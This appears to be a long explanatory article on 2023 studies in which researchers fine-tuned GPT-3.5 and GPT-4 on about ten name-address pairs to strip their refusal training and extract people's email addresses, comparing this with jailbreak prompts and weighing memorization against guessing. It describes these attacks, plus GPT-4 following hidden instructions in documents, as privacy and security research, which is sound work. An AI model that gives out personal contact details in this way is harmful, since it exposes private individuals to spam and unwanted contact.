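# Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to leak personal email addresses

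## Why did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 know email addresses, and what stopped them from giving them out?

In late 2023, two research teams found that a little extra training made OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 give out people's email addresses, which the models normally refused to do. Each team used about ten training examples, each pairing a real person's name with their email address. The retrained models then produced correct addresses for people who were not in those examples.

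GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In 2023 they were the models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI also sold developers access to them over the internet. OpenAI first pretrained them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, then trained them to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Customers could then fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Roughly, the models learned the email addresses during pretraining, later training made them refuse to reveal the addresses, and fine-tuning made them reveal some anyway.

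### How addresses got into the training data

AI companies gather pretraining data by crawling the web, which is full of email addresses, so OpenAI didn't have to collect them on purpose. *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists personal pages, social media, forum profiles and online databases among the sources, including collections of companies' internal email. Academic papers are another source, since they usually print their authors' addresses under the title, as *The Janus Interface* does for all ten of its authors.

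OpenAI never published a list of what it trained these models on. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledged that the sources may include publicly available personal information. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a later model, says that the model's public data came mostly from standard machine-learning datasets and web crawls, and that OpenAI filtered it to reduce personal information.

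The standard dataset that matters most here is the Enron corpus, which holds about half a million emails of employees of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made the emails public during its investigation of the company, and the people in them never consented, as Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. The emails come from only about 150 users, according to *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of privacy and other risks in compressed models. But they also mention those users' correspondents, and Chen and colleagues extracted more than 34,000 names from half the corpus. Privacy researchers like the corpus because it is public, so they can ask a model for someone's address and check the answer.

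GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were probably trained on the Enron email corpus, but outsiders have had to infer this. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, note that the corpus is part of the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text used to train the open GPT-Neo models. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hypothesized from this that OpenAI had used the Enron emails too, and then tested the models for traces of them.

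### Storing an address and producing it

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights after each batch of predictions to make the text that actually came next a little more likely. An address that appears once among billions of pages may barely change the weights, but one that recurs in signatures, message headers and contact pages repeatedly shifts them in the same direction, until the model can complete it. Researchers call this memorization, meaning that the weights store a particular piece of training data in some form.

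A memorized address exists in GPT-4 only as a tendency to produce certain characters after certain other text. That tendency is spread over weights that the model also uses for everything else, so there is no list of addresses that an engineer could open, search or delete a line from.

Extraction means getting a model to output something it has memorized. It depends heavily on the prompt, so a model can fail to produce an address it has memorized. *DecodingTrust* tested extraction with about 3,300 name-address pairs from the Enron emails. It left out addresses at enron.com because those mostly follow a first-name, last-name pattern, so a model could construct them without having memorized them. Given the passage that came just before an address in the original email, GPT-3.5 completed up to 5.23% of the addresses correctly and GPT-4 up to 3.97%. Longer passages generally worked better. Given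 only a person's name, with no hint of the domain (the part after the @ sign), the models answered correctly less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt included five worked examples from other people.

The testers concluded that the models hold addresses in their weights but rarely connect them to the right name, which seems fair. A success rate of a few per cent is decent evidence that the weights held some Enron addresses, but it is a poor guide to how many, and the preceding passage may sometimes contain a name or another clue that makes a guess easier. Someone who wants a particular person's address needs the model to connect the name to the address, and in mid-2023 ordinary prompting mostly failed to get it to do so.

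### What refusal training changes

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as requests for someone's contact details. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. If they prefer polite refusals to requests for private information, the model learns to refuse such requests politely.

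The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says OpenAI fine-tuned its models to reject requests that would violate someone's privacy. It compares answers to other kinds of request from before and after this training. For example, an early version of GPT-4 answered a question about laundering money without detection, while the version OpenAI released in March 2023 apologized and declined. OpenAI describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they illustrate refusal training but don't show how reliably it works.

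Safety training can teach a model to refuse without removing the addresses it stored in pretraining, because the training signal depends only on the model's answer. A refusal earns approval whether or not the weights still contain the address. One habit of refusing also covers millions of names, whereas erasing the addresses would mean finding and removing the trace of each one. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque et al., 2023) cites an account in which safety training is a "wrapper" around what a model learned earlier.

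In *DecodingTrust*, testers told GPT-3.5 which domain an email address belonged to and then asked for the address in different wordings. A full-sentence prompt got the right address 0.21% of the time, while a terse prompt laid out like two fields of a form got it 5.01% of the time. GPT-3.5 tended to answer the full sentence with "unknown" or "unavailable", and the testers suspected that OpenAI had trained it against questions phrased that way. The names and domains were the same in both cases, so the model already had what it needed to produce the address, whether from memory or by a good guess, and the terse wording drew it out more often.

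Fine-tuning reaches it more thoroughly. FAR AI, the research organization where Pelrine and colleagues did their work, explained its experiment in a blog post, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), with an invented Alice who wants the private address of an invented Bob. Suppose Alice types "What is Bob's email address?" into the ordinary GPT-4. The model apologizes and replies that it cannot share personal contact details. Alice then fine-tunes GPT-4 on ten questions of exactly this form, each about some well-known person and each followed by that person's real address. She types her question about Bob again. This time the model answers with a bare address, bob@example.com, although Bob was in none of the ten examples. (The address may also be wrong. A model that has stopped refusing will often produce something that merely looks right.)

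Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of extracting addresses partly to refusal and partly to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a model learned earlier. They argue that fine-tuning removes the refusal and also restores the weakened link between names and addresses.

The best recent evidence for a second barrier comes from Zhang and Mireshghallah, who worked with newer models whose weights are public. They collected 200 Enron name-address pairs and discarded every address that a standard pattern could generate from the name. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, produced 15.5% of these addresses when given several attempts per name. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about a thousand trivia questions, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The training data contained no email addresses, yet the share of addresses the model produced rose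 to 37%.

The trivia could not have taught DeepSeek the addresses, so they must have been in the weights beforehand. The model produced none of the 100 invented Enron addresses on a control list, before or after the training, so the rise was not simply due to it making more things up. Refusals cannot account for the rise either, because the model refused 8.78% of the requests both before and after. Most of the missing addresses were ones DeepSeek had trouble retrieving, rather than ones it refused to give. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refuse such requests more readily, so the balance may have been different for them, but the result shows that a model can have an address stored even when it seems not to.

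### What a fine-tuning API lets a customer do

Until August 2023 the public could send GPT-3.5 questions but could not retrain it. On 22 August OpenAI opened a paid fine-tuning API for the model. Customers upload a file of sample conversations, OpenAI uses the file to train a custom version of the model on its own machines, and customers can then ask that version any question.

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* suggests fine-tuning the model to always answer in German, write in a company's tone of voice, or return its output in a fixed data format. In OpenAI's example, training on a file of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for three passes costs $2.40. At that rate, training on ten one-line questions and answers costs about a cent. OpenAI also used an automatic moderation filter to check uploaded data for harmful training examples.

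Customers can adjust some training settings and monitor the run's progress, as OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* describes. They never see the model's weights. They also don't see the pretraining data, so a customer who gets an address out of a fine-tuned model cannot look up where it came from.

Pelrine and colleagues call a fine-tuning customer's access "gray-box" because it falls between the two kinds that studies of attacks on language models had usually assumed. With black-box access, an attacker can only send text to the model and read its replies, while with white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can inspect or alter them. A fine-tuning customer can't see the weights but can choose the examples used to change them.

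Fine-tuning lets a user train away a model's refusals and then ask directly for what it used to refuse. A user with only black-box access has to find a wording that gets past the refusal, and OpenAI can train the next version of the model against that wording. Previously, only people who had a model's weights could train away its refusals, and OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

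Fine-tuning for GPT-4 came later. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced an "experimental access program" for it in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). Developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply as quality and safety improved. The GPT-4 experiment therefore used a service that few customers could access yet, unlike the GPT-3.5 experiment, which used one already on general sale.

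### Who tested which model

People often merge the two studies, partly because they became widely known in the same week.

Chen and colleagues, a team mostly at Indiana University Bloomington, produced the GPT-3.5 result. Their paper, which is entirely about personal data, appeared as a preprint on 24 October 2023, two months after the fine-tuning API opened, and was published by a leading computer security conference in 2024. Their method, which they call Janus, recovers personal data by fine-tuning a model on a few real examples. They tested it on GPT-3.5 with names from the Enron corpus, and it recovered close to 70% of the addresses. They also tested it on Meta's Llama 2 and on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

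Email leakage was one of several problems that Pelrine and colleagues at FAR AI reported on 20 and 21 December 2023. They tested it only on GPT-4, asking for the addresses of 20 AI researchers, and confirmed at least half of the answers. They used GPT-3.5 in a different experiment, which measured whether fine-tuned models would comply with harmful requests. They also got GPT-4 to spread slanted claims about a politician and to plant a malicious link in computer code. Through OpenAI's tools for building assistants, they got it to run functions it should not have run and to follow instructions hidden in documents. Their report credits Chen and colleagues with the earlier finding on personal data.

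The New York Times brought the Indiana group's work to a general audience in an article on 22 December. According to a notice by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Researchers claim they found personal information using AI*, Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate and one of the Janus paper's lead authors, had obtained the addresses of more than 30 Times employees from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version OpenAI offered to developers.

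Neither team took anything from OpenAI's customer accounts, and the Enron addresses in the Indiana group's main test had been public for about twenty years. Some later coverage got the source of the addresses wrong, including a 2023 Business Today article headlined *Email used to log in for ChatGPT at potential risk*.

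## How were the addresses extracted, and how many were correct?

After fine-tuning on ten real name-address pairs, GPT-3.5 gave the correct address for 699 of 1,000 other people (70%), and GPT-4 gave it for 10 of 20 (50%). These rates aren't directly comparable because the two teams counted success differently. The GPT-3.5 team averaged over single answers, and by that method the GPT-4 rate could be as low as 10%.

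Like Alice in FAR AI's example, both teams fine-tuned the model on questions paired with real addresses, then asked it the same question about other people. They also checked the answers.

### GPT-3.5 and the Enron corpus

Chen and colleagues used software to find people's names in the Enron email corpus and pair each name with the nearest address in the same text. The resulting answer key is slightly unreliable, because the nearest address sometimes belongs to someone else.

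The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10 name-address pairs and, separately, on 100. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question three times and averaged the results. For comparison, they also tried to jailbreak the ordinary model, using prompts written to get it to ignore its refusal training. One version of the prompt included five real name-address pairs as examples.

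They measured how often the model answered instead of refusing, how often it produced an address of any kind, and what share of those addresses were correct. These are the Enron results:

| Model and method | Answered | Gave an address | Addresses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 10 pairs | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 pairs | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak | 100% | 83.4% | 0% |
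| GPT-3.5, jailbreak with five examples | 100% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on 100 pairs | 100% | 98.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2, jailbreak | 100% | 89.9% | 0% |
| Llama 2, jailbreak with five examples | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 stopped refusing completely after training on ten pairs. A hundred pairs did no better, and the small drop to 65.8% may be chance variation between training runs. The team had seen a similar pattern with GPT-2, where most of the gain came from the first ten examples.

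With 1,000 test names, sampling error is small (the 95% confidence interval around 69.9% is about 67% to 73%). The bigger uncertainty is how many correct answers were guesses based on Enron's usual address pattern.

The team also tested the method on where people live, using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about some people and then asked it about others. It got 14.9% right after training on 10 examples and 11.9% after 100, while the jailbreaks got less than 1%. Fine-tuning helped, but the scores were far lower than for the Enron email addresses. Part of the reason may be errors in the answer key. If the team paired names with places the way they paired names with email addresses, the "correct" answer was the place mentioned nearest to the person's name, which may not be where they live.

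### Why did Llama 2 get none of them?

The team fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model through Microsoft's Azure AI Studio for less than $20. The service required at least 100 training examples, so the team could not run the ten-pair test on this model. The fine-tuned model produced an address for almost every name, but all the addresses were wrong.

Chen and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 had never seen the Enron emails. Meta had said it tried to remove data from sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals, and the Enron corpus would be an obvious candidate for removal. Fine-tuning can't recover addresses that were never in the pretraining data. The team had better reason to think that the model had seen the WikiText articles, and fine-tuning raised the score on questions about those to 4.8%, from less than 1% with jailbreaks.

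The explanation is plausible, but a score of exactly zero is still odd. If most of the 100 training pairs followed Enron's usual address pattern, even a model that had never seen the corpus should have learned it and guessed a few addresses correctly.

### Could prompting alone have done as well?

Fine-tuning wasn't the only way to extract the addresses, despite the 0% for jailbreaks on GPT-3.5. A few months earlier, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, had recovered Enron addresses from ChatGPT with prompts alone.

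They asked for 88 addresses that appear often in the corpus, all at Enron's domain. When they asked directly, none of ChatGPT's first answers was correct. A jailbreak got 26 right (30%), and a longer, multi-turn one got 37 (42%). Taking the most common of five answers per person got 52 right (59%), not far below the 69.9% from fine-tuning.

The same prompts mostly failed on less predictable addresses. Li and colleagues tried 100 addresses from other domains that appear rarely in the corpus, and ChatGPT got none right. It got only 2 of 50 university staff addresses right. The researchers warn that ChatGPT may have guessed the common Enron addresses from the names.

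Another result in *DecodingTrust* contrasts with the 0%. When the prompt included five real name-address pairs from the same domain as the target address, GPT-3.5 got up to 44% of the addresses right and GPT-4 up to 48%, without any fine-tuning. None of these addresses were at enron.com. So five examples in a prompt could be very effective when they revealed the correct domain, though they did almost nothing when they came from other domains.

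Chen and colleagues got no correct addresses from the same kind of prompt. They report that the jailbroken model mostly produced addresses outside Enron's domain, which would explain a very low score. Their model was probably also better defended than the one Li's team had tested in the spring, since OpenAI had already blocked most of the eight published jailbreaks they tried. They also asked about different people from those Li's team asked about. None of this fully explains why they got no correct addresses even with five Enron examples in the prompt. In their own tests, the much weaker GPT-2 got up to 18% of Enron addresses when given examples.

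The 0% is best read as a result for the specific jailbreaks and version of GPT-3.5 tested. Fine-tuning probably extracts more addresses than prompting, but the gap is probably smaller than 70% versus 0%.

### The New York Times employees

The Indiana team also used fine-tuning to get addresses of people outside the Enron corpus. In *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT's Model*, an article for The New York Times, White reported that the team obtained both work and personal addresses of the newspaper's employees. According to the Oman Observer's reprint, *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on a short list of verified names and addresses of Times employees, and the model then returned addresses for others. Of the work addresses, 80% were correct. Many of the personal addresses were wrong, some by only a few characters.

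This shows that the method could work on people whose addresses had nothing to do with Enron, but it's weak evidence of how often it works. The article doesn't report how many training pairs were used or how many of the addresses were work addresses. The 80% figure also comes from sample output that the researchers chose to share with the newspaper, so we can't know how typical it was. The gap between work and personal addresses is more informative. Employers usually follow a formula for work addresses, while people can choose almost anything for a personal one.

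### GPT-4 and twenty well-known people

The training file in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* contained the names and real email addresses of ten public figures, mostly AI researchers but also a pop star and two chief executives. The FAR AI team added ten invented names, each with an answer like "I don't know this person, so I can't tell you their address", presumably to discourage the model from making up an address for every name. The rest of the file was unrelated conversation, which the team included because of OpenAI's moderation filter.

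They then asked about 20 people who were not in the training file. The paper calls them AI researchers, though they include several heads of AI companies and an investor. The team asked about each person five times, in the same words as in the file, and counted a person as a success if at least one answer was correct.

By that count, GPT-4 succeeded for ten people. The team called eight of the ten addresses easily guessable, meaning a simple combination of the person's full first name, last name and a domain. The blog post by Pelrine and colleagues gives the result as "at least 10 of the 20" because the team could count only the addresses it could verify.

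### What does 10 out of 20 mean?

Asking about 20 people five times each gives 100 answers. For each of the ten successes, between one and five answers were correct. So between 10% and 50% of all the answers were correct, assuming the model's answers about the other ten people were all wrong. The paper doesn't report the exact share.

Allowing five attempts can inflate a score. If each answer independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. A model that is right only 13% of the time would therefore succeed for about half the people.

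In practice the effect is usually smaller, because the model gets some people's addresses right nearly every time and others never. Li and colleagues scored the same ChatGPT answers both ways. Their best single jailbreak got 42% right on one answer per person and 80% when any of five counted, compared with the 93% the formula would have predicted. Their direct requests got none right on the first answer and 8% when any of five counted.

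Twenty people is also a very small sample. If they had been chosen at random from a larger group, 10 successes out of 20 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73% for the true success rate. Counting only the two successes where the address was hard to guess, the interval would be about 1% to 32%. The sample wasn't random, because the team chose famous people, whose addresses have probably appeared online more often than most people's.

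### Telling the right answers from the wrong ones

Both teams could check at least some of the answers against addresses they knew to be correct. Someone who wants an address they don't already have can't check this way. If Alice asks the fine-tuned model for Bob's address five times and gets five different plausible answers, nothing in the answers shows whether any of them is right, or which one.

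The GPT-3.5 model trained on ten pairs gave an address every time, so about 30% of its answers were wrong addresses that looked just like the right ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in a simpler setting, where a model continuing the phrase "please send an email to" will almost always write something in the form of an address, whether or not that address exists. Its researchers therefore count an address as leaked only if they can find it in the model's training data.

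Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on the common Enron addresses from 42% to 59%. But when Li and colleagues did the same for the 100 rarer addresses, they got an address for 98 people, and all 98 were wrong. So agreement between answers is weak evidence that an address is correct, and Alice would still need to confirm it some other way. A spammer would care less about errors, since emailing a wrong address costs almost nothing.

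### What the GPT-4 test left out

The FAR AI team says that GPT-4 normally refuses to give out email addresses, but the team didn't report asking the untuned model about the same 20 people. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* does include this kind of comparison for another experiment, in which the untuned model gave fully harmful answers to less than 1% of 520 dangerous requests. The team is probably right that GPT-4 would refuse a plain question like the one in the email test. But in *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 correctly completed up to 21% of addresses with no examples when the prompt included the domain.

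The more serious omission is a guessing baseline. With five attempts per person, someone could have got quite a few of the 20 addresses right just by combining names with the domains of well-known employers, since eight of the ten successes were guessable by the team's own definition.

Researchers still leave out this kind of check. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes a study that fine-tuned newer models to reproduce books. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text from a model's earlier training, but objects that the study ran no negative controls, which are tests where memorization could not explain a match. A suitable control for the GPT-4 test would have been 20 similar people whose addresses came into use only after OpenAI collected its training data, so that any correct answers would have to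 be guesses.

### Did GPT-3.5 leak more than GPT-4?

This can't be settled by comparing 69.9% with 50%, because GPT-3.5's figure is an average over single answers, while GPT-4 had five chances per person. With five chances, GPT-3.5 would score above 69.9%, and GPT-4 would probably score below 50% if it were scored on single answers.

That doesn't necessarily confirm that GPT-3.5 leaked more, because the two teams also asked about very different people. Several websites host the Enron emails, so many of those addresses may have appeared repeatedly in GPT-3.5's training data. The people in the GPT-4 test are far more famous, but their addresses weren't necessarily as easy to find. The teams also checked the answers differently, the Indiana team against the Enron corpus and the FAR AI team against whatever addresses it could verify.

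A fair comparison would require fine-tuning both models on the same pairs and asking both about the same people the same number of times. The FAR AI team tried to fine-tune GPT-4 on two of the Indiana team's datasets, but OpenAI's moderation filter blocked them.

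## Did the models remember the addresses or guess them?

The models probably remembered some addresses and guessed others, but neither team ran the test that would show how many of each. Experiments on smaller models, whose training the researchers controlled, show that fine-tuning can bring back addresses that a model learned and then lost. They also show that a name and an employer are often enough to construct an address, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that the model remembered it.

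### What fine-tuning might be doing

Fine-tuning may only remove the model's refusals. In that case, the model could already link names to addresses before fine-tuning, and a jailbreak that stops the refusals should work about as well. Fine-tuning should also not help extract addresses from a model that never learned to refuse.

Fine-tuning may restore access to addresses that the model lost through catastrophic forgetting during later training. Such forgetting can be shallower than it looks. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retraining a network on a small fraction of the old data quickly revived its performance. On this account, training on ten Enron pairs revives the general task of matching names to addresses, which also restores access to other people's addresses. Fine-tuning should then help with addresses from the pretraining data, including odd ones, but not with others.

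Fine-tuning may instead teach the model a format. From ten examples, the model can learn that addresses look like firstname.lastname@example.com and then fill in any other name. If so, most of its correct answers should be guessable addresses, and it should do equally well on people who don't appear in its training data.

These explanations don't exclude one another. GPT-3.5 could stop refusing, recall how Enron formed its addresses, and fill in the name from the question.

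### Teaching GPT-2 the addresses and making it forget them

Chen and colleagues couldn't inspect the internals of GPT-3.5, so they reproduced the whole sequence on GPT-2. GPT-2 never had refusal training, so any gain it shows must come from restored access to memorized addresses or from the format.

1. They trained GPT-2 on half of their Enron texts until its predictions on the other half stopped improving.
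2. They trained it on WikiText until its predictions on the Enron texts stopped getting worse.
3. They fine-tuned it on 30 name-address pairs from the Enron texts it had seen, then asked for other people's addresses.

After the WikiText training, the largest GPT-2 got 0.11% of about 10,000 addresses right. After fine-tuning on the 30 pairs, it got 35.19%.

The team warned that Enron's usual address pattern could inflate the result, so they repeated the test on 3,283 addresses outside the enron.com domain. On these, the score rose from 0.19% to only 3.71%, or from about 6 addresses to about 122. That is still a twentyfold increase, but with so few correct answers outside enron.com, nearly all those in the main test were probably at enron.com.

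Two further results suggest format learning. After training on a single pair, which is enough to show what an Enron address looks like, GPT-2 already got 15.47% of the Enron addresses right, about half of what it managed with 30 pairs. The team also varied how many of 50 training pairs had yahoo.com addresses. When all 50 did, nearly 90% of the addresses the model produced were at yahoo.com, although enron.com dominates the corpus. If the model had mainly been retrieving stored addresses, the domains in the training pairs should have mattered less.

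The study's clearest evidence of memory comes from social security numbers. The team ran the same procedure on Ai4Privacy, a public dataset that includes usernames and social security numbers. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on 30 pairs raised the share of correct numbers from 0.06% to 2.08%, or from 1 to about 34 out of 1,618. Nobody can work out a nine-digit number from a username, so GPT-2 had almost certainly retained some of these numbers through the WikiText training. The other 98% were lost, or at least fine-tuning didn't recover them.

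Chen and colleagues could have measured guessing by asking the fine-tuned model about people who appeared only in the half of the Enron texts that GPT-2 never trained on. They don't report doing this.

### What changed inside GPT-2

The team also looked at the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a piece of text. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Suppose two models read the same batch of texts. Put one layer's representations from the first model in a matrix X and from the second in a matrix Y, with one row per text, and subtract each column's average. In its simplest form, the score is

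CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that both models arrange the texts in the same way relative to each other, ignoring rotation and overall scale. A score of 0 means that the two arrangements have nothing in common.

Chen and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2 just after it had learned the Enron pairs with the same model at later stages. After the WikiText training, the representations of Enron pairs were still similar in most layers, especially the early ones, and had changed most in the last layer. Fine-tuning on 0.1% of the pairs raised the similarity in every layer and returned the last layer almost to its earlier state, even though the comparison used none of the fine-tuning pairs. The team concluded that forgetting leaves most of the mechanism for the task intact and that a few examples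 restore the rest.

That is plausible, but a high CKA score can't show that a given address is in the weights. The score summarizes a batch of texts that differ only in the name and address. Two models could represent a request for a particular person's Enron address in the same way even if only one of them could complete it. Every character of an address has to be right, and a change that ruins one address might barely move the score. The layer-by-layer comparison also leaves out the original GPT-2, before it was trained on any Enron emails. If that model scored high too, the similarity would only show that none of this training changed GPT-2 much.

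The team also tried fine-tuning on Enron pairs that GPT-2 had never seen, and on random strings. Pairs from GPT-2's earlier training brought its representations closest to their old state. Unseen pairs and random strings had similar effects in layers 1 to 8, but random strings did much worse in layers 9 to 11. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that Janus works best with pairs from the original training data. But they compared only CKA scores here and don't report how many addresses the model got right after training on unseen pairs, which would have tested the format explanation much more directly.

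### The same fine-tuning on a model that never saw the addresses

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a better control, comparing two versions of GPT-2 Medium. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who jailbroke ChatGPT.) One version was trained on 3,000 Enron name-address pairs. The other was trained the same way but without 100 of those pairs, which served as the test. Both were then trained on WikiText to make them forget.

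The version trained on the 100 test pairs still got 42% of them right, and the version that hadn't trained on them got 13%. The 13% shows what guessing alone achieves here, since that model had learned what Enron addresses look like but had never trained on these. Guessing was also easier than it would be in real life, because the team made each first and last name from the part of the address before the @ sign.

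The team had the model that had seen the test pairs generate candidate addresses, and fine-tuned it on the 50 to which it assigned the highest probability, instead of on real pairs. This fine-tuning trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to any copy of the model. The adapter raised the model's score from 42% to 63%. When the team attached the same adapter to the model that had never seen the test pairs, that model's score stayed at 13%.

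If fine-tuning mainly taught a format, the second model should have improved too. This result is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning restores access to something the model learned earlier. It isn't conclusive, because an adapter trained on one model may work less well on another, and the team didn't train a separate adapter for the second model.

The fine-tuning data also didn't have to contain the answers. In a separate test, Li and colleagues generated the training examples from new names that weren't in the original data, and checked that none of the test addresses were included. The score still rose from 42% to 57.3%. Shuffling the names in the training examples made no difference, and the model again reached 63%. It's hard to see how mismatched names and addresses could teach a model to build an address from a name, though they could easily remind it of the task.

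The effect has limits, as these results for GPT-2 Medium show:

| What the model had been through | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the test pairs, then WikiText | 42% | 63% |
| Learned other pairs, then WikiText | 13% | 13% |
| Learned random addresses, then WikiText | 1% | 1% |
| Moderate unlearning | 71% | 71.3% |
| Strong unlearning | 32% | 32% |

For the random addresses, the team paired invented names with usernames of 12 random characters. The model had learned 95% of these addresses before the WikiText training but then forgot nearly all of them, and fine-tuning brought back none. Recovery seems to depend heavily on a connection between the name and the address. A model may need only a partial memory of an address when it can guess the rest from the name.

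Unlearning here means training a model specifically to stop giving certain answers, unlike WikiText training, which makes it forget addresses only as a side effect. After unlearning, fine-tuning recovered almost no addresses. But the team tested only one unlearning method on one model, and used the model's own guesses as training examples.

Fine-tuning on real pairs can recover many more addresses than fine-tuning on self-generated examples. In an earlier version of their experiment, on addresses outside Enron's domain, self-generated examples raised the score only from 46% to 46.7%, while real pairs raised it to 80.7%. Both 2023 teams used real pairs. The 80.7% is far above the 3.71% in the Janus paper, but the model that scored 80.7% had learned only 714 pairs and still remembered almost half of them when the fine-tuning began. The experiment also had no otherwise identical model that hadn't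 seen those pairs, so some of the gain may be better guessing.

### How much does a name give away?

The distinction between memorizing an address and associating it with its owner comes from *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* In that paper, a model has memorized an address if it can complete it from the text that preceded it in training, and has associated the address with its owner if it can produce it from a prompt containing the owner's name. The paper reports tests of GPT-Neo on 3,238 addresses from the Enron corpus that were outside the enron.com domain.

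When given the text that preceded each address, the largest GPT-Neo completed 8.80% of the addresses correctly. The best name-based prompt got 1.24% right. The same prompt got 0.19% right on an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data, so most of the 1.24% probably came from memory.

When the prompt included five real pairs from the same domain as the target, the model's score rose to 37.06%, but a simple rule that built addresses from common patterns scored 46.85%. Only 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers departed from those patterns. Once the prompt revealed the domain, memory added very little beyond what the rule could guess. Ten Enron training pairs reveal the domain in the same way.

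Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, go further and argue that guessing explains most of the leakage that earlier studies reported. They tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using training data they could search. They measured each address's overlap with the prompt, roughly the longest run of characters the two share, divided by the length of the address. They counted a correct answer as evidence of memorization only if the overlap was low.

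Given a name, the largest model produced the right address for 0.06% of prompts. About 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, usually with a username very close to the person's name. When the name and username overlapped less than average, the model produced no correct addresses in any language. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, it succeeded only when the prompt gave the name in Latin letters. The models could also produce correct addresses that weren't in their training data.

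This is a good argument against counting every correct address as a memory, but the overlap rule throws out any address that resembles its owner's name, even if the model had memorized it. The rule can therefore only give a minimum number of memorized addresses. Luo and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, and their models got so few addresses right that there was little to explain. Their conclusion also doesn't fit the DeepSeek-V3.1 result, since the Enron addresses in that test followed no standard pattern.

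### Why length settles the question for books but not for addresses

People who study the memorization of books and articles avoid counting lucky guesses by requiring long matches. Cooper explains that the usual standard for extraction is at least 50 tokens of matching text, or about 37 words. Each additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so a match that long is very unlikely to occur by chance.

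GPT-3.5 passes this test. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT to continue passages of text instead of holding a conversation. More than 23% of their attempts then produced at least 50 tokens that matched existing text word for word, and they could reconstruct parts of particular news articles and books. They checked the matches against nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web.

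They also found that when they prompted the ordinary GPT-3.5 with random snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of its output was copied text of that length. For a related OpenAI model without the same chatbot training, the figure was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the chatbot training hides memorized text without removing it. So fine-tuning through OpenAI's API can bring out text that GPT-3.5 memorized. But continuing an article is a different task from finding a stranger's address by name, and the 23% doesn't measure how often the model can find an address.

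An email address is only a few tokens long, so it can't meet the 50-token standard. The evidence for memorization depends instead on how hard the address is to guess. There are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible usernames of 12 random letters and digits, so a single correct one would be overwhelming evidence of memorization. Hundreds of correct firstname.lastname addresses might be no evidence at all, because a model could guess them from people's names. Studies of email addresses therefore need to control for guessing rather than rely on a length threshold.

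### Applying this to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Removing refusals can't fully explain GPT-3.5's 69.9%, because the jailbreaks also stopped the refusals but got no addresses right. However, the jailbreaks' answers mostly lacked Enron's domain, and fine-tuning on ten Enron pairs would correct that without helping the model recall any stored address.

When Chen and colleagues excluded enron.com addresses from the GPT-2 test, the score fell to about a tenth. They didn't repeat the GPT-3.5 test this way. If GPT-3.5 behaved similarly, most of its 699 correct answers were addresses that someone could have worked out from a staff list and the usual address pattern. The 13% from *Sleeping Secrets* can't be used to estimate how many GPT-3.5 could guess, because GPT-3.5 is far better than GPT-2 Medium at picking up a pattern from a few examples.

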